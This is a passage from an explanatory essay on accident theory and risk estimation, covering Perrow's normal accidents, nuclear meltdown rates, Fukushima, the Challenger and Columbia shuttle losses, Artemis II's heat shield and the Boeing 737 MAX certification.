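In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some technologies because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. At Three Mile Island, closed valves in one system led to a leak in another, and the leak made a gauge misleading. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so closely on the last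 that operators have no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so there is usually time to deal with a mistake in one department.

Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Several small failures are enough to cause one if they combine in a way nobody expected.

In Perrow's view, adding safeguards can make accidents more likely. The relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Each backup adds parts that can fail and more ways for parts to affect each other. People may also take more risks when they trust a backup. In a fault tree, an extra pump lowers the calculated risk unless the analyst accounts for the new ways it could cause trouble.

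Perrow also thought that the people who run such systems face contradictory demands. Operators need freedom to improvise when something puzzling happens, but a tightly coupled system leaves time only for drilled responses under central control. He doubted that any organization could allow for both.

### High-reliability organizations and nuclear near misses

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organizations operate safely despite obvious dangers. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed their good safety records to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems and a willingness to learn. On a carrier, at least three people check the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the most junior sailor can call off a landing. The researchers called such groups high-reliability organizations and saw backups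 and overlapping duties as a source of safety.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had strong reasons to prevent accidents and no weapon had ever detonated by mistake. But he found many near misses, some of them caused by safety measures.

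During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Someone had wired the alarm wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

In 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept bombers circling there to confirm that the early-warning radar station was intact. If the bomber had hit the station, the loss of both would have looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better.

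Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with separately written programs described earlier, was less persuaded. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, she, Dulac and colleagues argue that the near misses can support either theory, because they can be taken to show how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. Similarly, a plane crash seems to support Perrow, while a falling crash rate seems to support his opponents. They found no systematic way to settle the dispute, and blamed vague and shifting definitions.

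Perrow classified whole industries by their complexity and coupling. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous, although airliners rarely crash. He rated manufacturing as much less prone to such accidents, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which often have them. He admitted in a footnote that he may have partly inferred an industry's coupling from how often it had accidents. If so, the accident record can't also count as evidence for his theory.

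Leveson and colleagues found a similar weakness in the evidence that organizations can master tight coupling. The success of air traffic control doesn't show this, because engineers deliberately made the system loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. Researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather. A junior sailor can safely call off a carrier landing because the surrounding sky is usually empty, whereas a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft.

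They also argued that both schools confuse reliability with safety. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part worked as specified. When the legs unfolded, they produced a brief signal that the software read as touchdown, so it shut off the engines too soon. A fault tree that covers only component failures would not include this accident.

The criticism of Perrow's chart is hard to answer, since he conceded much of it himself, though Leveson does have her own method of safety analysis to promote. It weakens his account of Three Mile Island less, because that account is about one plant and doesn't depend on ranking industries. Leveson and colleagues agree that complexity and coupling make a design riskier, but they think engineers can often reduce both, and that removing a hazard usually works better than adding another backup.

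### Counting meltdowns

By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. The historical meltdown rate depends on what counts as a meltdown and which reactors belong in the total.

| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one accident each | 3 | 1 in 5,000 reactor-years |
| Every reactor core that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 3,000 |
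| The same, leaving out Chernobyl and all reactors of its type | 4 | About 1 in 3,700 |

The rate would be even higher if it included partial meltdowns at early power reactors, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. The estimates in the first section, published after Fukushima by the physicist M. V. Ramana in 2011 and by Behnam Taebi and colleagues in 2012, are roughly six to fifteen times as high as the 1975 figure.

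Fukushima is better counted as one accident when testing a calculated rate, because the same wave led to all three meltdowns. If the true rate was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years was about 4%. At the study's upper limit of one in 4,000, the expected number was nearly four. The record therefore fits the pessimistic end of the 1975 range much better than the middle. This test is rough because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and most of these reactor-years came from other countries.

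By the rule of three, even 15,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would have ruled out only rates above one per 5,000 reactor-years, at 95% confidence. The operating record is therefore far too short to confirm a claimed rate of one per 20,000, although the meltdowns that have occurred can cast doubt on it.

### How experts explained Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake off Japan's coast cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. Its backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded most of them. Three reactors lost cooling, and their cores melted over the next few days. According to Downer, the plant's safety assessments had relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and treated the backup generators as independent. In fault-tree terms, the analysts had multiplied the generators' separate failure probabilities,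 which is invalid when a single flood can disable several generators at once.

In a 2014 paper, *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer asked why the accident had not discredited risk calculations for other plants. He argued that officials and experts kept explaining the accident in ways that set it apart and left those calculations unchallenged. Some said the wave was larger than anything the plant had been designed for, so the calculation had not really failed. Others blamed an old design, an operator that ignored warnings, or a regulator too close to the industry. The chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry called it a disaster "Made in Japan". Still others accepted that the assessments had been wrong but said engineers had since corrected them. Experts had earlier dismissed Chernobyl as irrelevant to Western plants.

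Defenders of nuclear power reply that these differences are real and that a risk assessment should account for them. Chernobyl had no containment building like the one that held at Three Mile Island, and a tsunami can't reach a plant in Ohio. The Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of similar height, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

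Downer accepts that reactors vary widely in type, generation and site. But he argues that if those differences make one plant's accident irrelevant to another plant, they make its accident-free years irrelevant too. An industry therefore can't cite thousands of safe reactor-years from many designs while excluding the designs that had meltdowns.

The defenders are right that a particular flood is weak evidence about an inland plant's risk of flooding. But analysts at any plant can make the same kind of mistake, by underestimating a rare natural hazard or overlooking something that would disable all the backups at once. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had already doubted the American study's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk. The NRC itself acted as if Fukushima mattered elsewhere when, in 2012, it ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps, generators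 and other equipment for a long loss of power, whatever the cause.

Downer's larger worry is that a very low calculated probability discourages people from preparing for an accident. He notes that American evacuation plans assumed small leaks, and that at the time of Fukushima the NRC's fallout models reached only 50 miles. Operators also often put several reactors on one site, so trouble at one can spread to the others. He suggests once again studying the consequences of a major accident, as Brookhaven did in 1957, however unlikely the accident seems.

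### What regulators do with the numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept developing probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island, and in 1989 it published a draft study of five plants that updated and extended the *Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC describes its approach as "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

Regulators can also use a plant's PRA to judge how serious a fault was after they find it. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, gives the example of a broken emergency pump. If inspectors found that one of the two pumps in the worked example had been out of order for six months, the emergency system would have failed in about one leak in 100 during that time, instead of one in 850. The broken pump would therefore have added about one chance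 in 22,000 of core damage.

The inspectors can work out the same figure for other faults and deal with the worst first. If they have misjudged how often pipes leak, the figures for all faults that matter only during a leak are off by the same factor, so the order of those faults stays the same. The order is less trustworthy when they compare a broken pump with a weak flood wall, because a mistake about how often floods happen affects only the wall's figure.

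## The Challenger launch decision and competing explanations of one accident

Unlike nuclear regulators, NASA did not apply probabilistic risk assessment to the space shuttle as a whole. It calculated the risk of some parts but assessed the complete system only qualitatively, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*.

On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. People largely agree about what happened in the joint, but they still disagree about why experienced managers and engineers went ahead with the launch.

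### How the joint worked

Each booster was a steel tube full of solid fuel. Workers at the launch site stacked it from four segments, joined at three "field joints". At each joint, the lower rim of one segment slid into a U-shaped channel around the top of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal it. Putty protected them from the burning fuel.

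At ignition, gas pushed against the putty, and the air trapped behind the putty forced the first ring into the gap between the metal parts. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the joint in the same way. The rings had to move quickly, because the rising pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap.

Thiokol had expected pressure to close the gap. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a 1977 test in which engineers filled a casing with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The gap instead opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that this mattered, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.

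Cold made the problem worse because cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985, Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint would open. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol thought the second ring in a real joint had little chance of sealing later than a third of a second after ignition.

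The second ring also had drawbacks. The Air Force's Titan rocket, on which Thiokol based its design, had only one ring per joint. To fit two, Thiokol lengthened the rim, which made it bend more. Workers checked the seal by blowing air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty. At ignition, hot gas shot through these holes and burned the first ring. NASA nevertheless raised the air pressure in the check from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a leak. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint. In the Commission's table, six of the next 15 did, all after NASA raised the pressure.

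### How damage became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Each time it did, engineers and managers found a reason to continue flying.

| Date | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Did not report it at the headquarters review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the second ring might not work once pressure had opened the joint | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
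| February 1984 | Gas burned rings in two joints on one flight | Calculated that burns could not exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas got past the first ring in two field joints | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and gas burned the second ring too | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |

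The April burn was almost twice the maximum NASA had calculated. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed. He blamed a weak leak check for letting a bad ring through, and said field joints already had the stronger check. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the burn should also have made NASA doubt its calculation for the field joints. Her objection was sound, because a leak check before launch could not show that a cold ring would move fast enough at ignition.

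By then, some engineers were alarmed. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a July 1985 memo that they could lose a flight. Thiokol and Marshall then briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a solution. In October, Boisjoly's colleague Robert Ebeling wrote "HELP!" at the start of a memo about delays in redesigning the seals.

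### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah faxed their charts to NASA, and a long conference call began at 8:45 p.m. Florida time.

Boisjoly argued that cold would make the first ring slower to seal, and that if gas got past it, the joint might open too far for the second ring to seal. He pointed to the plate tests and to the January 1985 flight, on which gas had blackened the grease between the rings along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of another. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended delaying the launch until the rings were at least 53°F.

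Testimony in the Commission's report shows that NASA had real objections. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. In two tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed, though in a test device rather than an actual joint. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. The proposed limit of 53°F was also odd, since it was the temperature of the flight with the worst leak. It was the lowest temperature they had experience with and did not show where the joint became safe.

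Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch, and one of them faxed NASA a signed statement. Nobody told the two most senior shuttle managers about the dispute.

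Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove. Five of Challenger's six field joints held the next morning, so no one could have proved that cold rings always fail.

### The flights without damage

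The people on the call compared only flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. But finding out whether damage is more common in the cold also requires knowing how many cold and warm flights had no damage.

| Temperature of the joints | Flights whose boosters engineers examined | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
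| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

(The Commission counted 20 warm flights, but the boosters from one of them sank.)

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones would be about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between "cold" and "warm" was chosen by looking at the results. All four cold flights also came after NASA increased the leak-check pressure. Counting only the 15 flights after that change, the chance is still only about 1 in 90, so the pressure doesn't explain the pattern. Including the nozzle joints weakens the pattern much more. Ten of the 19 warm flights then count as damaged, and the chance rises to about 1 in 9, so to see the pattern clearly an engineer had to set aside the nozzle joints as well as choose the right flights.

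Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the record more formally in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which fits a curve for how the probability of an event changes with some condition. If p is the probability of damage to one field joint's first ring and T is its temperature in °F, their curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T

The chance p that a ring is damaged is about 3% at 75°F and 82% at 31°F, the estimated temperature of Challenger's joints. At 82%, about five of the six rings should be damaged. But most damaged rings still sealed, so to estimate the risk of disaster, Dalal and his colleagues also needed the chances that gas would pass a damaged ring and that the second ring would then fail. They estimated a probability of at least 13% that one or more of the six field joints would fail catastrophically at 31°F, compared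 with about 2% at 60°F. If the joints fail independently, 13% for all six corresponds to about 2.3% for each.

These estimates are uncertain because nobody had launched a shuttle within 22 degrees of that temperature. In a later reanalysis, Jackson found that at 36°F, 95% intervals for the number of damaged rings ran from one to six. The statistician Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that nobody could tell from the data which curve to trust so far below the temperatures of earlier launches. Estimates for the later steps towards disaster also relied on very few cases.

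The graphic designer Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers could have stopped the launch with a clear graph of damage against temperature. Boisjoly and three colleagues, including the philosopher Wade Robison, replied in 2002 that the engineers didn't have the temperatures they needed for every flight. They accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, which can differ considerably. He also combined different kinds of damage into one score, while the engineers were specifically worried about gas getting past the rings.

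Their reply is convincing about the evening of the call, when the engineers had only a few hours to prepare, but less so about the year before. Thiokol had connected cold with leaks in February 1985, but the Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA carefully analysed the flight history afterwards. Even a good graph might not have persuaded managers at Marshall, since it would have shown damaged O-rings but no lost shuttles.

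### Four explanations of the decision

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer." It thought senior managers would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

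Poor communication explains the night of the call well, but it explains less about the preceding years. The Commission itself found that the August 1985 briefing gave headquarters enough detail to require a repair before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work in its own inquiry, put more weight on years of poor technical decisions than on poor communication.

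In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman thought managers had lost touch with the size of the risk. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from management. By management's estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate just below 1 in 100.

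The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss couldn't settle the dispute, because by the rule of three they exclude only risks above about one in eight per flight. But Feynman argued that a high risk should have shown up in near misses, and the burned rings were near misses. Officials had noted that one burn went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily, which shows no safety factor because the beam should not have cracked at all.

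He found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades sometimes cracked. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half the time that two test engines had survived. NASA eventually allowed blades to run for as long as the shortest time after which it had found a crack. Because the problem extended beyond the boosters, bad decisions on a single evening are a less satisfying explanation of the accident. His contrast between engineers and managers was not clear-cut, though, since engineers at the company that built the main engines put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300.

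The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. NASA had a formal procedure for waivers and used it. Engineers came to see O-ring burns as normal and judged each new one against the last instead of against the original design. She called this the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and stresses that no one has to act in bad faith for it to happen, because the people involved sincerely believe that they are acting safely.

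Vaughan's account explains why Thiokol's engineers had themselves supported earlier flights with damaged rings, which the story of brave engineers and reckless managers leaves out. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under conditions they had experienced before. On the night of the call, both sides argued from that experience but disagreed about whether 31°F fell outside it.

The claim that people followed the rules is only partly true. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to more senior managers, but Marshall did not report this one. It also failed to enter the first burn in its own system for tracking problems. In December 1985, Thiokol asked to close the unresolved O-ring problem. When the Commission asked an engineer why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." These were fairly ordinary lapses, but they kept the problem from people who might have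 seen it differently.

In *The Golem at Large* (1998), Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch emphasized how uncertain the evidence was. They described the launch decision as a disagreement between competent engineers that looked clear only after the explosion. During the televised hearings, Feynman had put a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water to show that it lost its spring. Collins and Pinch replied that the engineers already knew cold made rubber stiff, but didn't know whether it would stiffen enough to stop the joint from sealing.

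Tests after the accident support Collins and Pinch. The Commission reported that when the gap in the joint started at 0.020 inches, a ring usually sealed even at 25°F. When the gap started at 0.004 inches, the average on Challenger's failed joint, the ring did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently without a leak only at 55°F. Nobody on the call had known that a tight joint was more dangerous. The squeezed ring filled its groove, leaving no room for gas to get behind it and push it into place.

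Uncertainty about the joint did not justify launching. The managers could have waited for a warmer day, and the engineers had already identified a plausible way for the joint to fail. Collins and Pinch explain why the decision was difficult, but they explain less well why doubt counted in favour of launching.

### Why one accident can support several causes

These explanations are mostly compatible. Challenger would probably have survived if NASA had redesigned the joint in 1977, if Lund had refused to change his advice, or if the morning had been warmer. The joint design, Lund's reversal and the cold were all causes in ICAO's broad sense. Investigators can't tell from a single accident which mattered most, because they can't rerun the launch with one of them changed.

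People also judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Those who had been told that the British won said they would have given it 57% without knowing the outcome, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

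Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight bias affects judgements about precautions. They asked one group whether a city should pay for an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case the bridge caused a flood. A second group saw the same evidence, but learned that the city had hired nobody and a flood had followed. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second thought the city had been negligent not to take it. A warning about hindsight made almost no difference to a third group.

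The launch decision may still have been unreasonable. Boisjoly and his colleagues objected before the launch, without the benefit of hindsight, though hindsight may explain why people later found the evidence overwhelming. If the 13% estimate was right, Challenger had an 87% chance of getting through the launch without a field joint failing. If it had, Marshall might have cited the flight as evidence that the rings worked at 31°F.

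What investigators find also depends on how they think accidents happen. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) compared eight manuals that Swedish organizations gave their accident investigators. For each manual, they identified the underlying theory of accidents, the causes investigators were meant to look for and the remedies it encouraged. They argued that the theory limits what an inquiry can find. For example, an investigator with a checklist of failed barriers may not ask how people came to accept a hazard. Because the study examined only manuals, it doesn't show how much investigators' findings would change if they used a different manual. Testing that would require giving the same accident to several teams, as the Ispra researchers did with reactor calculations.

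### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned through the atmosphere. Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The history of foam loss before the Columbia accident resembles that of the O-rings. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on about four-fifths of the flights with good enough photographs to check. Managers came to treat foam loss as a source of repair work between flights. Three months before the accident, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and NASA kept flying.

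While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers stopped the requests. The engineers again had to prove a danger, without the images that could have shown it. They also estimated the damage with a formula based on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam about the size of the one that hit Columbia at a section of wing, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

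The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had repeated the mistakes of Challenger. This is the best evidence for Vaughan's theory, but it is not independent. She testified to the board and then helped its staff with the organizational part of the report, so the investigators already had her theory in mind when they looked at NASA. Still, the photographs, the cancelled requests and the earlier foam strikes don't depend on her interpretation.

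The Columbia case has the same limitation as Challenger, because people studied its history after it ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how normalization works but not how often it leads to failure. To learn that, researchers would need cases in which an organization accepted an anomaly and nothing bad happened. Without such cases, they have the same problem as the engineers who looked only at flights with damaged O-rings.

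### Artemis II

In 2022, NASA's Artemis I mission sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. The capsule's heat shield is meant to char and wear away gradually on the way home. Instead, charred material broke off in more than a hundred places. NASA had already attached a shield of the same design to the next capsule, and it then had to decide whether four astronauts could fly with it on Artemis II.

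NASA announced its explanation in December 2024. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again. Between the two dips, the shield stayed hot enough to produce gas inside, but its porous outer char formed too slowly for the gas to escape, so pressure built up and cracked the material. Engineers had missed this because they had tested the shield at higher heating rates, at which the char formed quickly and let the gas out. The harsher test hid the weakness, as it had in the engine test where the bird never reached the core.

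NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's path to reduce its time under the conditions that caused cracking. NASA argued that a crew on Artemis I would have been safe, and that Orion's structure could survive even if much more of the shield came off. An independent review team agreed with NASA's account of the cause.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, argued that NASA's models could not reliably predict how cracks in the heat shield would start and spread. He also saw the same habits that had preceded the loss of both shuttles. In January 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a meeting at which engineers took Camarda and other outsiders through the data. Camarda still opposed the flight. Another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, was satisfied that the shield was safe enough to fly, though he agreed it was not the one NASA would have wanted.

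Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes people who stop seeing an anomaly as a warning. The argument for applying it here is that NASA accepted damage its designers had not expected, on hardware that would have been expensive and slow to replace. But NASA also spent two years on the problem, reproduced the cracking on the ground, changed the flight, argued about the risk in public and planned a more porous shield for later missions. Thiokol and Marshall, by contrast, had kept flying while they investigated. The term fits poorly when the people involved have identified the anomaly and disagree about whether the remedy is good enough.

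Artemis II flew in April 2026 and its crew returned safely. That alone is weak evidence that the heat shield was safe, since a crew would also return safely 95% of the time with a shield that had a one-in-twenty chance of killing them. The condition of the shield is better evidence, because NASA had predicted less damage on the new path. After its first inspections, NASA reported that much less char had broken off than in 2022.

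## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions in certification and disputes over cause

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. As with Challenger, investigators agree on most of the physical sequence but not on what else to count as a cause.

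*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how the aircraft was approved. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

In 2011, Boeing needed to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. But the 737 sits low to the ground, because in 1967 passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage in by hand. The new engines would not fit under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

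This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When test pilots pulled the MAX into a tight turn at a high angle, the control column became easier to pull, but the FAA requires a smooth, steady resistance. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

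Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabilizer. They trim, or balance, the aircraft by moving the stabilizer itself with an electric motor. If the stabilizer moves far enough in the nose-down direction, the elevators are too weak to hold the nose up.

The MAX has a vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that vane gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but five seconds after they stopped, MCAS started again. If MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the crew reversed only 2, the stabilizer would end each cycle half a degree further towards a dive.

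Mechanics had just fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a second-hand sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it for several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. According to the committee, the tanker's MCAS took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to move it. Pilots could also cancel MCAS by pulling back on the control column.

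### The safety assessment

Engineers grade each possible failure by the harm it could do. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's job noticeably harder, is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one is allowed about once in 10 million. Only a "catastrophic" failure has to meet the limit of once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres, and neither rating required it to use a second sensor. It based these ratings on the assumption that pilots would see the nose drop, recognize a "runaway stabilizer" and carry out a drill they already knew, switching off the trim motor and turning a wheel by hand. It assumed they would respond within four seconds, as FAA guidance allowed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, conducted by the FAA, NASA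 and nine foreign regulators, later found no studies to support that guidance.

Boeing had some evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the slow response in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The committee replied that the slower pilot had tried to intervene and failed.

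One failure in two attempts is very weak evidence of how often crews would fail, since at 95% confidence it is consistent with any rate from about 1% to 99%. But the result was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on all of them.

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit on its stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The low-speed version also no longer required a strong g-force to activate, so a broken angle-of-attack vane could now trigger it by itself.

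Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before this change and did not redo it. Its hazard table still gave the old limits. Three hours after senior managers approved the new version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2022 of defrauding Boeing's customers.

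In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting two days later decided that no redesign was needed to deal with a false sensor reading.

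Boeing's tests could not have corrected that judgement, because they left out the sensor failure. In the simulator, engineers moved the stabilizer as a faulty MCAS would and timed the response. The NTSB pointed out that a faulty vane also causes other problems. On the accident flights, it set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude warnings, before MCAS first activated. The crews therefore had to identify a runaway stabilizer while dealing with what looked like several unrelated faults. The alert for disagreement between the two vanes did not work on most MAX aircraft.

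The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which MCAS had also activated but the crew landed safely. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the assessment and concluded that Boeing had not broken any rules.

### The FAA's calculation after the first crash

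On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to update the MAX's manual with a reminder of the runaway-stabilizer drill and a list of nine possible signs of trouble. FAA officials had deleted the name MCAS from the draft because they thought an unfamiliar term would confuse pilots. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, later told Congress that the list was too general to help a crew recognize an MCAS failure.

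On 3 December, FAA analysts estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life. The committee gives that life as 30 years for 4,800 aircraft, or 144,000 aircraft-years, which works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At 3,300 flight hours per aircraft a year, that is one crash per 32 million hours, a rate about 30 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

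The FAA concluded that the software had to change but that the MAX could keep flying until a fix arrived, which it expected by July 2019. This decision looks less reckless given that the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes covered the fleet's whole life. The 387 MAX aircraft in service by March 2019 would log about 226 aircraft-years in the seven months before the fix, which at the FAA's rate means a 2% chance of another crash. The second crash came three months into that period.

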